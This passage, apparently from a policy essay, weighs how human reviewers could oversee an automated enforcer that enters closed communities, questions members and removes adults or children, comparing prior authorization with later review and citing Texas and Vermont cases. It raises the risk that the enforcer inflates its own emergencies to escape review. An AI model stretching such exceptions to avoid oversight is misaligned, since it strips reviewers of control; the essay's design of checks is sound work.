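Entry should normally need a vote in favour, because it frightens people and an interrogation can't be undone. A reviewer should be able to answer within hours. If the enforcer reasonably believes somebody inside is in immediate danger, it should be able to enter at once, but it should tell the reviewer as it does so and apply for approval within a day. The seven days that surveillance law allows would be too long while the enforcer's machines are in the dormitories.

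The elders could, however, use the hours of waiting to coach witnesses or move the people who want to leave. The calculation above suggests that prior authorization is the wrong choice if the delay lets even one violator in twenty escape. But the elders can do this only if they suspect an intervention. The enforcer's request is secret, so the delay usually does little harm unless they already know that the woman has talked to the enforcer. The reviewer should first ask whether they know, and answer faster if they do.

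The emergency exception could also become the usual route, since the enforcer is the first to decide what counts as an emergency. Reviewers could track how often the emergencies it claimed turned out to be real, and suspend the exception if too many did not. They could also refuse to count emergencies caused by the enforcer's own questions, which would be a stricter rule than the one in *Kentucky v. King*.

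Permission to enter should cover only entry. In Texas, officials who had an order to see one girl and her baby ended up removing hundreds of children. The drilling rule in the test ban treaty is a better model, in which the enforcer must return to the reviewer before each more intrusive step. This would slow the enforcer down when it was learning the most, but a reviewer already following the case could answer quickly.

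### Removing people

Removing an adult who wants to leave is different from removing a child whose parents want to stay. If a woman tells the enforcer, away from the elders, that she wants to go, later review is enough, because a delay would keep her confined and she can return if she changes her mind. But she may not feel free to refuse a powerful machine at her door, so an independent human could talk to her soon after she leaves and make sure she knows she can go back.

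In cases involving children, the enforcer should need permission for each child, based on evidence about that child. The parents should have a chance to answer first unless warning them would endanger the child. If a child is in immediate danger, the enforcer could act at once, but a judge who had not approved the entry should hear the family within a day. Vermont did this for forty children in 1984, while families in Texas waited two weeks for a hearing.

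The main objection is that a strict rule may leave children with people who abuse them, which can do as much lasting damage as taking them from a good home. If the body in the second row of the table mistakenly refused 10 percent of justified requests instead of 1 percent, the harm under prior authorization would be 1,562, compared with 950 under later review. A closed community can also make refusals more likely by hiding its children's names, as the church in Vermont did. Permission to enter and speak to the children would help, because it requires less evidence than permission to remove them and could provide the evidence the judge lacks.

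A judge who doubts the evidence also has options besides removal and refusal, such as letting a doctor examine the child, ordering regular visits, or making a suspected adult leave the house. Each would reduce the harm of a mistaken refusal, though the last works only if the judge knows who the abuser is.
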